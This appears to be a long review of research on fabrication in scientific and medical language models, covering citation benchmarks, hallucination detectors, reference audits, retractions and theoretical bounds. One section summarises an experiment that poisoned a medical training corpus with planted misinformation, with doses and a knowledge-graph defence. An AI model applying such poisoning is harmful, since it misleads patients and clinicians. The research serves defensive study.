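The best model scored 0.625 on the hard answers. If half of the answers are false, marking every answer as false would score 0.67, since precision would be 0.5 and recall 1.

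General models were better at this than medically fine-tuned ones. The result is more convincing because the team had favored false answers that fooled general models, which should, if anything, have given the medical models an advantage.

Still, the finding is weak evidence about which models fabricate more. A model can detect a false answer by comparing it with what it learned in training or with a passage in the prompt, but to produce a true answer it has to recall the fact itself. It might recognize a wrong drug mechanism and still write a different wrong one when given an open question. Most of the false answers in MedHallu also differ from the fabrications that Galactica and BioGPT produced. About 76% misinterpret the question, for example by describing what vitamin C does when the question is whether it helps patients with sepsis survive. Only 0.5% invent evidence, such as a clinical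 trial that never took place.

Two changes improved detection without further medical training. Supplying the relevant passage from the paper let the model check the answer against it, and allowing the model to reply "not sure" made its remaining verdicts more precise. Together with related changes, these raised precision and F1 scores by up to 38% over the original results.

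## Scientific models tested against their own base models

The medical pairs mostly answered exam questions, while *Finetuning with Scientific Data Increases Hallucinations* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested free writing. Its benchmark, SciFactCheck, is the most direct test so far of whether scientific training reduces fabrication. Seven scientific models, and the general models behind them, wrote about 2,500 concepts and then listed references. No scientific model was clearly better than its base model at giving real references, and most scored lower mainly because they gave fewer references. These results support a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

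### The seven pairs

The scientific models come from four families, whose developers trained them in quite different ways.

SciLitLLM is based on Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5. Its developers continued pretraining on 73,000 textbooks, 625,000 journal articles, and general web text, which made up almost half of the tokens. They then fine-tuned it on more than 3 million instructions, most of them general. ScienceOne-AI, a project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built S1-Base on the newer Qwen3. The model card, *S1-Base*, lists training on 170 million scientific papers, followed by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on scientific problems.

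The other two families had no continued pretraining on papers, as far as their developers have disclosed. SciTulu is Tulu 2, a general model descended from Llama 2, fine-tuned on general instructions and about 70,000 examples from SciRIFF, a set of tasks built from scientific literature. OpenScholar is Llama 3.1 Instruct fine-tuned on SciRIFF and 130,000 synthetic examples, and it normally answers from papers that a search system finds. So only four of the seven pairs, those of SciLitLLM and S1-Base, directly test the effect of training on papers and textbooks. The SciTulu and OpenScholar pairs show the effect of fine-tuning on tasks about papers.

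### How the test works

Abu Ahmad and colleagues collected 500 concepts from each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioral sciences, and arts and humanities. Most came from the titles and abstracts of review papers with more than 100 citations, but the humanities concepts came from articles in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The concepts include silver nanoparticles, the gig economy and deconstruction.

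For each concept, the test had five steps:

1. The model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words, closed-book and without citations, at a temperature of 0.3.
2. A second model split the paragraph into short claims that someone could check separately, such as "Exosomes can carry genetic material."
3. A scoring program called OpenFActScore picked the five most relevant paragraphs from the review that had supplied the concept. A small Google model, Gemma, then judged whether they supported the claim. The score is the share of supported claims, with a penalty for short answers.
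4. A second program, VeriScore, compared each claim with Google search results instead. To save time and money, the team ran it on only eight models, which included three of the pairs.
5. The original model received its own paragraph and an instruction to find academic references that supported it.

Software then looked up each reference in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications. It counted a reference as real if CrossRef listed a title that was at least a 90% match, or if the reference's identifier led to such a title. It ignored the authors, year and journal, because these often differ slightly even for real papers.

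One person checked the software's verdicts on 115 references by hand. The software was right about 90% of the time, accepting eight invented references and rejecting three real ones. Counting real titles also has limits, because only 25 of the 35 references that existed were relevant to the concept. The ten irrelevant ones were all in the humanities.

### How CiteVal scores a list of references

The team's citation score, CiteVal, combines precision and recall in the same way as the F1 score in MedHallu. Here, precision is the share of a model's references that are real. Recall compares the number of real references with a target of five, the median number that models gave, and stops rising once a model reaches the target. If *n* is the number of references and *v* the number of real ones:

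precision = *v* / *n*

recall = min(*v* / 5, 1)

If a model gives five references and two are real, precision and recall are both 2/5, and CiteVal is 0.4. The team calculated this score for each concept and averaged the results.

If at most five references are real, CiteVal simplifies to 2*v* / (*n* + 5), which makes it easy to see how list length affects the score.

| References given | Real | Invented | CiteVal |
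|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, 40% of the references are real, but the longer list scores higher. A model that gives two real references and invents nothing scores lower than one that gives five real and five invented. A model that declines to give any references scores zero, the same as one that invents them all. CiteVal therefore measures how useful a reference list is, so a low score does not by itself show that a model fabricates more.

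### All seven scientific models scored lower

The scores in the table below are means, except those for the two SciTulu pairs, which are medians. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two models' scores divided by the scores' typical spread.

| Scientific model | Base model | CiteVal, base model | CiteVal, scientific model | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8 billion weights | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.23 |
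| SciLitLLM, 7 billion | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.250 | 0.212 | 0.14 |
| SciLitLLM, 14 billion | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.323 | 0.278 | 0.15 |
| S1-Base, 8 billion | Qwen3 | 0.274 | 0.164 | 0.47 |
| S1-Base, 32 billion | Qwen3 | 0.373 | 0.231 | 0.51 |
| SciTulu, 7 billion | Tulu 2 | 0 (median) | 0 (median) | 0.39 |
| SciTulu, 70 billion | Tulu 2 | 0.333 (median) | 0 (median) | 0.49 |

With 2,500 concepts per model, any of these gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance. S1-Base, with 32 billion weights, scored lower than the general Qwen3 with 8 billion, so its fall was large enough to cancel the benefit of its size.

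### Fewer references or more invented ones?

An appendix gives the average number of references per concept and the number of abstentions. These figures and the simplified formula allow a rough estimate of the share of references that were real.

| Scientific model | References per concept, base → scientific | Abstentions out of 2,500, base → scientific | Estimated real share, base → scientific |
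|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8 billion | 9.3 → 5.7 | 5 → 21 | 31% → 31% |
| SciLitLLM, 7 billion | 8.0 → 5.6 | 1 → 230 | 20% → 21% |
| SciLitLLM, 14 billion | 5.7 → 5.5 | 1 → 40 | 30% → 27% |
| S1-Base, 8 billion | 12.5 → 5.9 | 3 → 110 | 19% → 16% |
| S1-Base, 32 billion | 7.7 → 5.7 | 3 → 304 | 31% → 23% |
| SciTulu, 7 billion | 1.1 → 0.2 | 1,223 → 91 | too few references |
| SciTulu, 70 billion | 5.1 → 2.1 | 7 → 7 | 46% → 45% |

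The estimates leave out abstentions. The estimates for the larger SciTulu pair use scores from the team's first title check, which let through more fakes because it accepted an 80% match. The method also somewhat underestimates the real share for models whose lists vary a lot in length, as SciLitLLM's did, so the small drop for the larger SciLitLLM may not be real.

For OpenScholar, the smaller SciLitLLM and the larger SciTulu, the share of references that were real hardly changed. These models scored lower than their base models because they gave fewer references or abstained more. The smaller SciTulu rarely abstained, but it gave almost no references of its own, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues note that it tended to copy the two sample references in the prompt. Its base model often did the same, so comparing the two shows almost nothing about fabrication.

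S1-Base is different because it gave a smaller share of real references than its base model. In the larger pair, this lower share accounts for about three fifths of the fall in CiteVal, and abstentions and shorter lists account for about a fifth each. In the smaller pair, shorter lists account for more than half of the fall. S1-Base still gave fewer fake references in total in that pair, about five per concept compared with about ten from Qwen3, which gave much longer lists.

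The team counted more abstentions from the scientific models, but its count includes responses from which the software could extract no references. A badly formatted list could therefore be counted as a refusal, so the higher count doesn't show that these models were more cautious.

The estimates are still evidence against the idea that scientific training prevents fabrication. Roughly four out of five references that S1-Base produced were fake, even though its developers had trained it on 170 million papers, each with a list of genuine references.

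### Claims in the paragraphs

The results for the paragraphs were less consistent. OpenFActScore fell in five pairs, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The biggest drop was from 0.671 for Qwen3 to 0.605 for S1-Base, both with 8 billion parameters. Neither SciTulu model differed significantly from its base model.

Across all the open models, the general ones scored higher than the scientific ones, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.15. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen paragraph from a general model would outscore one from a scientific model only about 54% of the time.

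Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared three pairs of models on VeriScore, with mixed results. The smaller SciLitLLM scored lower than its base model (0.549 versus 0.594), and the larger SciTulu scored slightly lower (0.653 versus 0.662), but OpenScholar scored higher (0.629 versus 0.604). The team suggests that OpenScholar gained from its retrieval design, although the prompts supplied no documents.

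Length is a simpler explanation. VeriScore has the same form as CiteVal, but with a target of 19 claims instead of five references, so a model can score lower just by making fewer claims. SciLitLLM's paragraphs averaged 14.4 claims, compared with 17.1 for Qwen2.5, while OpenScholar made more claims than Llama 3.1. The share of supported claims, estimated from the averages, differs by about one percentage point or less in each of the three pairs.

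Length can't explain the lower OpenFActScore results for S1-Base in the same way, because S1-Base made more claims than Qwen3. But OpenFActScore checks each claim against a single review paper, so it counts a true claim as unsupported if the review doesn't mention it. A model that adds more detail is more likely to make such claims.

#### Agreement with human judges

Human judges gave little support to the claim scores. Two people with at least a bachelor's degree in each field assessed 958 claims written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's search-based Sonar. For each claim, they decided whether it was specific enough to check and, if so, whether the evidence supported it. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

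κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, on whether a claim can be checked | 77% | 0.29 |
| Two people, on whether it is supported | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore and people | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore and people | 61% | 0.05 |

OpenFActScore, the only claim score available for all seven pairs, agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. VeriScore agreed with them almost as well as a second person did, but the judges mainly consulted the same search snippets that VeriScore used, which probably raised the agreement. The snippets were also not always scholarly, and Facebook was the most common source of evidence for arts and humanities.

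The claims themselves are part of the difficulty. For example, the judges disagreed about whether anyone could check the statement that silver nanoparticles "provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", since it doesn't say what the coatings are superior to. Agreement on whether a claim was supported was lowest in the humanities, with a kappa of 0.06, compared with 0.57 in the life sciences.

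An unsupported claim might be an invention, a learned falsehood, a vague statement or a fact missing from the evidence. The paragraph scores don't distinguish between these. The citation results are much better evidence about fabrication, despite CiteVal's flaws, because it is fairly easy to check whether a paper exists.

### Confident wording without matching confidence

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also reported that scientific training made models sound more certain but assign lower probability to their own words. A program rated how certain the wording of each sentence was, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then averaged the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token it wrote. The table converts those averages back into a typical probability per token.

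| Scientific model | Certainty of wording, base → scientific | Typical token probability, base → scientific |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8 billion | 4.79 → 4.79 | 70% → 69% |
| SciLitLLM, 7 billion | 4.78 → 4.75 | 89% → 84% |
| SciLitLLM, 14 billion | 4.81 → 4.79 | 89% → 90% |
| S1-Base, 8 billion | 4.85 → 4.91 | 91% → 87% |
| S1-Base, 32 billion | 4.83 → 4.85 | 86% → 90% |
| SciTulu, 7 billion | 4.77 → 4.82 | 85% → 80% |
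| SciTulu, 70 billion | 4.79 → 4.80 | 81% → 84% |

The overall pattern holds when the team compares the scientific models as a group with the general ones. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. The academics who tested Galactica for The Conversation had a similar worry.

The individual pairs support this idea much less. Only two, the smaller S1-Base and the smaller SciTulu, clearly combine more certain wording with lower probability. In the larger SciLitLLM, both measures moved the other way. The changes in wording are also tiny, at most 0.06 points on the six-point scale, and a reader would probably not notice them.

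Token probability is a poor measure of confidence in a fact. A model that has learned a fact well may have several good ways to phrase it, which lowers the probability of each word. Llama 3.1 had the lowest token probability of any general model in the study but one of the better citation scores. The older Llama 2 with 7 billion weights had the highest token probability, at about 92%, but gave no valid reference for at least half of the concepts. Researchers would have to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy claim by claim to show that it confidently stated claims it was unsure of.

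### Other differences within the pairs

Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for training method, paper selection or data mixture. Their results show the combined effect of everything a developer did to the base model.

S1-Base was also trained with reinforcement learning and on many scientific reasoning problems. Either might have changed how the model handles a request for references. Separating these effects would require a version trained on the papers alone, which the developers haven't released.

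A second possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites some of what a model learned earlier. The SciLitLLM pairs had the smallest falls in CiteVal, and SciLitLLM's developers had included a lot of general text and instructions in its training. That is consistent with forgetting, but the two model families differ in too many other ways for this to prove it. Abu Ahmad and colleagues also point to experiments in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts increased hallucination.

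The choice of prompt could matter too. Every model received the same instructions, although Jeong and colleagues had shown with medical pairs that a shared format can favor one model over the other. SciFactCheck's citation prompt asked for a particular reference style, separated by semicolons, with no additional information. Even in the hand-checked sample, the software extracted only 87% of the references correctly. A scientific model that had become worse at following formatting instructions would lose points for references it had actually given.

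The prompt also told the models to "find" references, though they had no search tool, and did not give them the option of answering "I don't know". This encourages fabrication in both the scientific model and its base model. A prompt with that option would show whether scientific training affects how often a model uses it, which this test can't.

The scientific models probably didn't do worse just because some questions fell outside their training. S1-Base was trained on mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science, astronomy and biology, while the questions also covered philosophy and the gig economy. But the team found that scientific models did worse in all five fields, including those closest to their training.

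The team seems to have become more cautious about its conclusion. The October 2026 conference listing on Underline, a site that hosts academic talks, gives the title as a question: "Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?"

### SciTrust 2.0

No independent replication of SciFactCheck seems to have been published yet. The nearest comparison is an earlier study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) tested four scientific and three general models on open-ended questions in chemistry, computer science, biology and physics. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from review articles, about 500 per field.

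Besides Galactica, the scientific models were SciGLM, FORGE and Darwin1.5. SciGLM's developers fine-tuned it on textbook material and problem sets. Oak Ridge trained FORGE on 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million articles. Darwin1.5 is a materials science and chemistry model built on Meta's first LLaMA.

The researchers used two automatic detectors. The first, SelfCheckNLI, has the model answer the same question several times and measures how often the other answers contradict the first answer. Like majority voting, it misses errors that the model repeats every time. The second, Lynx, is a language model trained to spot hallucinations. In this test, it compared each answer with the reference answer. The rates below are averages over the four fields.

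| Model | Weights | SelfCheckNLI | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (general) | not published | 7% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (general) | not published | 19% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout (general) | 109 billion | 41% | 55% |
| FORGE | 25.6 billion | 43% | 83% |
| Darwin1.5 | 7 billion | 45% | 69% |
| SciGLM | 6 billion | 47% | 73% |
| Galactica | 120 billion | 53% | 71% |

OpenAI's o4-mini did best on both measures, and all three general models beat all four scientific ones on SelfCheckNLI. But some models rank very differently on the two detectors. Claude had the second-lowest rate on SelfCheckNLI and the highest on Lynx. FORGE was the best scientific model on SelfCheckNLI and the worst on Lynx.

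Lynx may have flagged correct details that the reference answers did not contain. GPT-4o graded the same answers for overall quality. It gave Claude's about 0.8 out of 1, the second-best score, and FORGE's just under 0.5, the best among the scientific models. GPT-4o is not a neutral judge, since it wrote the reference answers and comes from the same company as o4-mini. Still, Claude is unlikely to have scored so high with a grader that had the reference answers if it had hallucinated in 83% of its answers.

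The general models' lead also can't be attributed to general training text, because the three models, all from 2025, differ from Galactica in other ways. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on roughly 40 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times the size of Galactica's corpus, and post-trained it to follow instructions, which it had not done for Galactica. Anthropic and OpenAI had also trained Claude and o4-mini to reason at length before answering. Size doesn't explain all of the lead, since Scout has slightly fewer weights than Galactica and uses only 17 billion of them for each token.

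The original *SciTrust* (2024) had the same limitation. It compared four scientific models with one general model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, which performed strongly overall. In the second study, Herron and colleagues could have compared at least one model, Darwin1.5, with its own base model, which is freely available, but they did not.

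## When the scientific corpus itself contains errors

The best support for the data-quality hypothesis comes from an experiment in which researchers at New York University trained models on the same corpus with and without a small amount of medical misinformation. Galactica's near-chance score on TruthfulQA had left open whether cleaner text reduces learned falsehoods, and the medical and scientific models differed from their base models in much more than the accuracy of their text.

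### Planted medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used The Pile, a public training corpus that includes PubMed text. They picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, they then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material about one of these fields with false articles and trained models on the altered corpus. These models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics than control models did.

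The team also looked for the smallest dose of misinformation that still did harm. It replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The two figures need not conflict, because the first is an increase and the second is a share of answers. The effect is modest by either measure, but it came from a very small amount of misinformation.

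The corrupted models did as well as the control models on all five medical benchmarks the team tried, likely because few exam questions concern the myths in the planted text. Neither changing the prompts nor instruction tuning repaired the damage.

A check on the finished answers worked better. It relied on a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the stated relationship in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Those two figures also give the precision:

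precision = (0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

Roughly one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The check does not depend on where an error came from, so it should catch an invented drug effect as readily as a myth copied from the training text. It may also flag true findings that are too new to be in the graph.

### Repeating errors and inventing them

The planted text is by far the most likely cause of the extra errors, because the corpora were otherwise the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that even tiny amounts of false text cause models to learn falsehoods, and that removing false text should reduce these falsehoods.

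Removing false text would not necessarily stop a model from inventing things, since deleting a vaccine myth does not supply a missing fact about an obscure drug. To find out whether false text is necessary for fabrication, researchers would have to train a model on error-free text and see whether it still makes things up.

The models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles did not target. They may have become more likely to repeat myths that were already in The Pile. Or they may have learned the general style of bad medical advice and made up new claims in that style, which would mean that false text can encourage fabrication too. A count of harmful answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

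### Invented references in published papers

Alber and colleagues planted the errors they studied, but the scientific literature already contains many. TechSpot notes that PubMed still contains outdated treatments. Since 2023, authors have also been publishing references that language models invented.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They had to tell invented references from real ones with typing errors, which they did in four steps:

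1. Software searched for each title in an index built from two large databases of papers. It accepted close matches, so a misspelled title could still count as real. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, set aside items that were not academic references and helped to correct titles that the software had extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% remained unmatched.
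3. The team looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if there was a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.
4. It compared the share still unmatched with the share before chatbots came into use, and counted only the excess as invented.

The last step, which separates invented references from ordinary errors, matters most. Suppose that 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025. The method treats 1.0% of the 2025 references as ordinary errors and the other 0.4% as invented. It therefore gives a rate for the literature as a whole but can't show whether any single reference was invented.

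| Collection | Invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

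Topaz, whose team had asked 26 models for missing references, also led an audit of biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. The audit covered nearly 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the team checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each paper it lists. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases searched. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences, such as informally shortened titles.

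This audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz's team found over three years. Much of the gap is probably because the *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references without PubMed identifiers. Each identifier belongs to a real record, so an invented reference will often lack one. Practical Neurology also points out that the team estimated precision but not recall, so its figures don't show how many fakes it missed.

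Anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate Zhao and colleagues' higher figure. Still, invented references were more common in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI, and both audits date the sharpest rise to mid-2024. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

Developers who build a corpus from recent papers can't solve this by dropping a few bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Choosing papers by venue, as Galactica's team did, would not help much either, because Zhao and colleagues found clearly higher rates only in the bottom tenth of biomedical journals by impact and clearly lower rates only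 in the top tenth.

Peer review seems to remove few invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Corrections after publication are also rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

### Retracted papers

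Journals can retract, or withdraw, a paper after publication, for example because its data are unreliable. The original text usually stays online, often in many copies, and the retraction notice is a separate document. A corpus can therefore contain both, and the model has to connect them.

Language models seldom recognize that a paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention, and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access, but the retractions were old enough to be in their training text. OpenAI's GPT OSS answered no in 82% of cases, Google's Gemma 3 in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%.

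These figures may understate what the models had learned about retractions, because many answers stated only that the supplied abstract did not mention one. The models had evidently learned something, since they described 12% to 18% of the retracted papers as retracted but only about 0.1% of the others. But this makes little practical difference, because someone who asks about a study's findings will get no warning if the model doesn't connect the paper with its retraction.

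The models reported few retractions, and they often invented details when they did. In one case, a model described a sound mathematics paper as retracted and fabricated a full notice for it, with the wrong journal, a volume number and a list of papers supposedly plagiarized. The study, however, is mainly about models' failure to correct what they have learned.

Using models to clean up a corpus is also difficult. Thelwall also asked the three models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 answered yes for about 97% or more of the articles in each of eight journals, so a filter based on its answers would discard almost everything. Thelwall checked some of the claimed errors by hand and found that the claims were sometimes wrong and sometimes about trivial slips.

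Other tests used complete chatbots and search tools, which may look papers up as well as recall them. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made specifically for research, did not do so for any paper. The team suggests that such tools may rely on databases that are slow to record retractions. If so, restricting a system to scientific sources does not help unless someone keeps those sources up to date.

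*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots 93 questions drawn from retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53 on it, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the particular paper behind a question, so the differences may reflect how much of the literature each model had learned rather than how well it avoided unreliable work. Lin and colleagues had found a similar pattern with popular myths, which larger models repeated more often.

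### Fringe papers and a made-up disease

Some papers are unreliable from the start. viXra is a preprint server for work outside the scientific mainstream, and many of its papers look much like ordinary physics. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a version of ChatGPT ten viXra papers on each of two subjects and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists then scored answers from this version and from ordinary ChatGPT out of ten.

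One question was whether a simple formula gives the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists know of no such formula. Ordinary ChatGPT answered that none was valid and received marks of 7 and 8. The altered version presented several formulas as correct and received 0 from both physicists. Most of its other marks were also at or near zero, although Collins and colleagues judged its answers fluent enough to convince a non-specialist.

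Both versions used GPT-5.1 with the same weights, so the experiment measures how closely the model follows supplied documents and instructions rather than what it learns from a corpus. Fringe papers in a training corpus would probably do less damage, since mainstream papers on the same subject greatly outnumber them. The altered version's errors were also not fabrications, because the formulas came from the papers.

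In a related public test in early 2024, Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition she had made up. One of the papers stated that it was entirely invented, and the acknowledgments thanked the crew of the Starship Enterprise. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

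Osmanovic Thunström described the project to Scientific American as a demonstration of how training data works. But the chatbots more likely picked up the disease through live web search, since at least some of them could search the web and a few weeks is a very short time for new text to enter a model's training. Researchers later cited the preprints in a journal article, which may have given the disease a more lasting place in the literature that future models learn from.

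### Corpora collected after 2023

Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which language models invent references, authors include them in published papers, and developers train new models on those papers. Any corpus that includes papers published after 2023 is exposed to this loop, however carefully its builders choose their sources.

Besides the planted misinformation, the clearest measured case of bad text affecting trained models is accidental. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, in which scanning software had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The term later appeared in some Iranian papers, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

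The team asked several models to complete passages from the original papers. GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model, did not produce the term, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The later models had learned a falsehood from scientific text, although they probably got it through a web crawl. The test shows that they can reproduce the error when given its original context, but it doesn't measure how often they use the term unprompted.

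Nobody seems to have measured a comparable effect from invented references, but two studies suggest that any such effect is small so far. Topaz and colleagues found that 26 models almost never reproduced the fake references that had appeared in print. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that 95.6% of the citations that at least three models agreed on were accurate. If the models had been learning fakes from the same papers, they would have agreed on false citations more often.

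Models probably won't reproduce a fake reference that appears only once in their training corpus. Galactica could seldom name the real papers that its corpus cited only once, and a fake one should be just as hard to memorize.

Contaminated papers also can't explain why models invent references in the first place. Galactica was already doing so in 2022, before the share of unmatched references began to rise. Even in August 2025, only about 0.3% of the references in PubMed Central were invented, while more than half of the responses in the 26-model test named a paper that the team could not find. So far, fabrication has affected the literature much more than contaminated literature has affected fabrication.

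That could change for fabricated references that spread from paper to paper. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. As more authors copy such an entry, it becomes common enough for a model to learn. It also becomes harder to detect, because the audit accepted a title as real if several papers cited it.

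## Controlled experiments: error-free text, rare facts and new facts

Nobody can assemble a scientific corpus free of false statements, so researchers have studied error-free text in other ways. Some have proved theorems about a hypothetical error-free corpus, and others have trained small models on database entries, where they could check every fact. Both groups found that models fabricate even when trained only on true statements. Other experiments varied how often facts appear in the training text, or fine-tuned models on true facts that were new to them.

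### An imaginary corpus with no errors

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which follow no rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A model cannot infer such a fact from the rest of the corpus, but it could learn enough about numbers to work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that statement. The proof assumes that the corpus consists of *n* documents sampled independently from the same source, that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that every statement is true.

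The theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to whole statements. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability *z* also occur in real text with an average probability of *z*, for every value of *z*. They measure the departure from this ideal as follows:

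miscalibration = ½ Σ |*g*(*y*) − *p̄*(*y*)|

Here *g*(*y*) is the probability that the model generates the statement *y*, and *p̄*(*y*) is the average probability, in real text, of all the statements that the model generates as often as *y*. The sum runs over all plausible statements, true and false.

The proof has three main steps:

1. Any finite corpus leaves out some true facts. To estimate how many, count the statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the corpus and divide by the total number of statements. This is the singleton rate. If many facts have come up only once so far, the next document will often bring a new one. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing.
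2. A calibrated model has to generate statements from outside the corpus about as often as real text contains them.
3. The model has no way to tell which of these new statements are true, and false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of the new statements it generates are therefore false.

For at least 99% of possible training corpora, this gives:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

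Here the hallucination rate is the probability that a generated statement is false. The bound also requires that, given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real facts often break this condition. For example, people have favorite lunches, and a model can learn them. *Innovation* (2026) examines a version of the bound with weaker conditions and points out that one of its error terms grows with the corpus. Once the corpus is large enough, that version no longer guarantees a hallucination rate above zero.

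### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The original theorem covers a model that generates text without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can abstain. They did so by comparing the task of writing a valid answer with that of judging whether a given answer is valid.

Any language model can be used to judge whether an answer is true. If a question has *E* possible wrong answers, the model accepts an answer when it gives that answer a probability above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate when it judges a mixture of half true answers and half random errors. For arbitrary facts that the corpus omits, the model can judge little better than by guessing, so it will write mostly wrong answers unless it abstains.

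For *N* training examples, the resulting bound again holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration at the judge's threshold. The singleton rate leaves out examples whose answer in the corpus is "I don't know".

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so a calibrated model should get at least roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong. The rate is a share of statements, not people. If the corpus covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 of them five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements, and the singleton rate would be only 4.8%.

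The bound also depends on other terms. Each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so 2/*E* is about 0.5%. The next table assumes perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%.

| Birthday statements | Appear only once | Sample-size term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 242% | none |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 0.5% | 18.9% |

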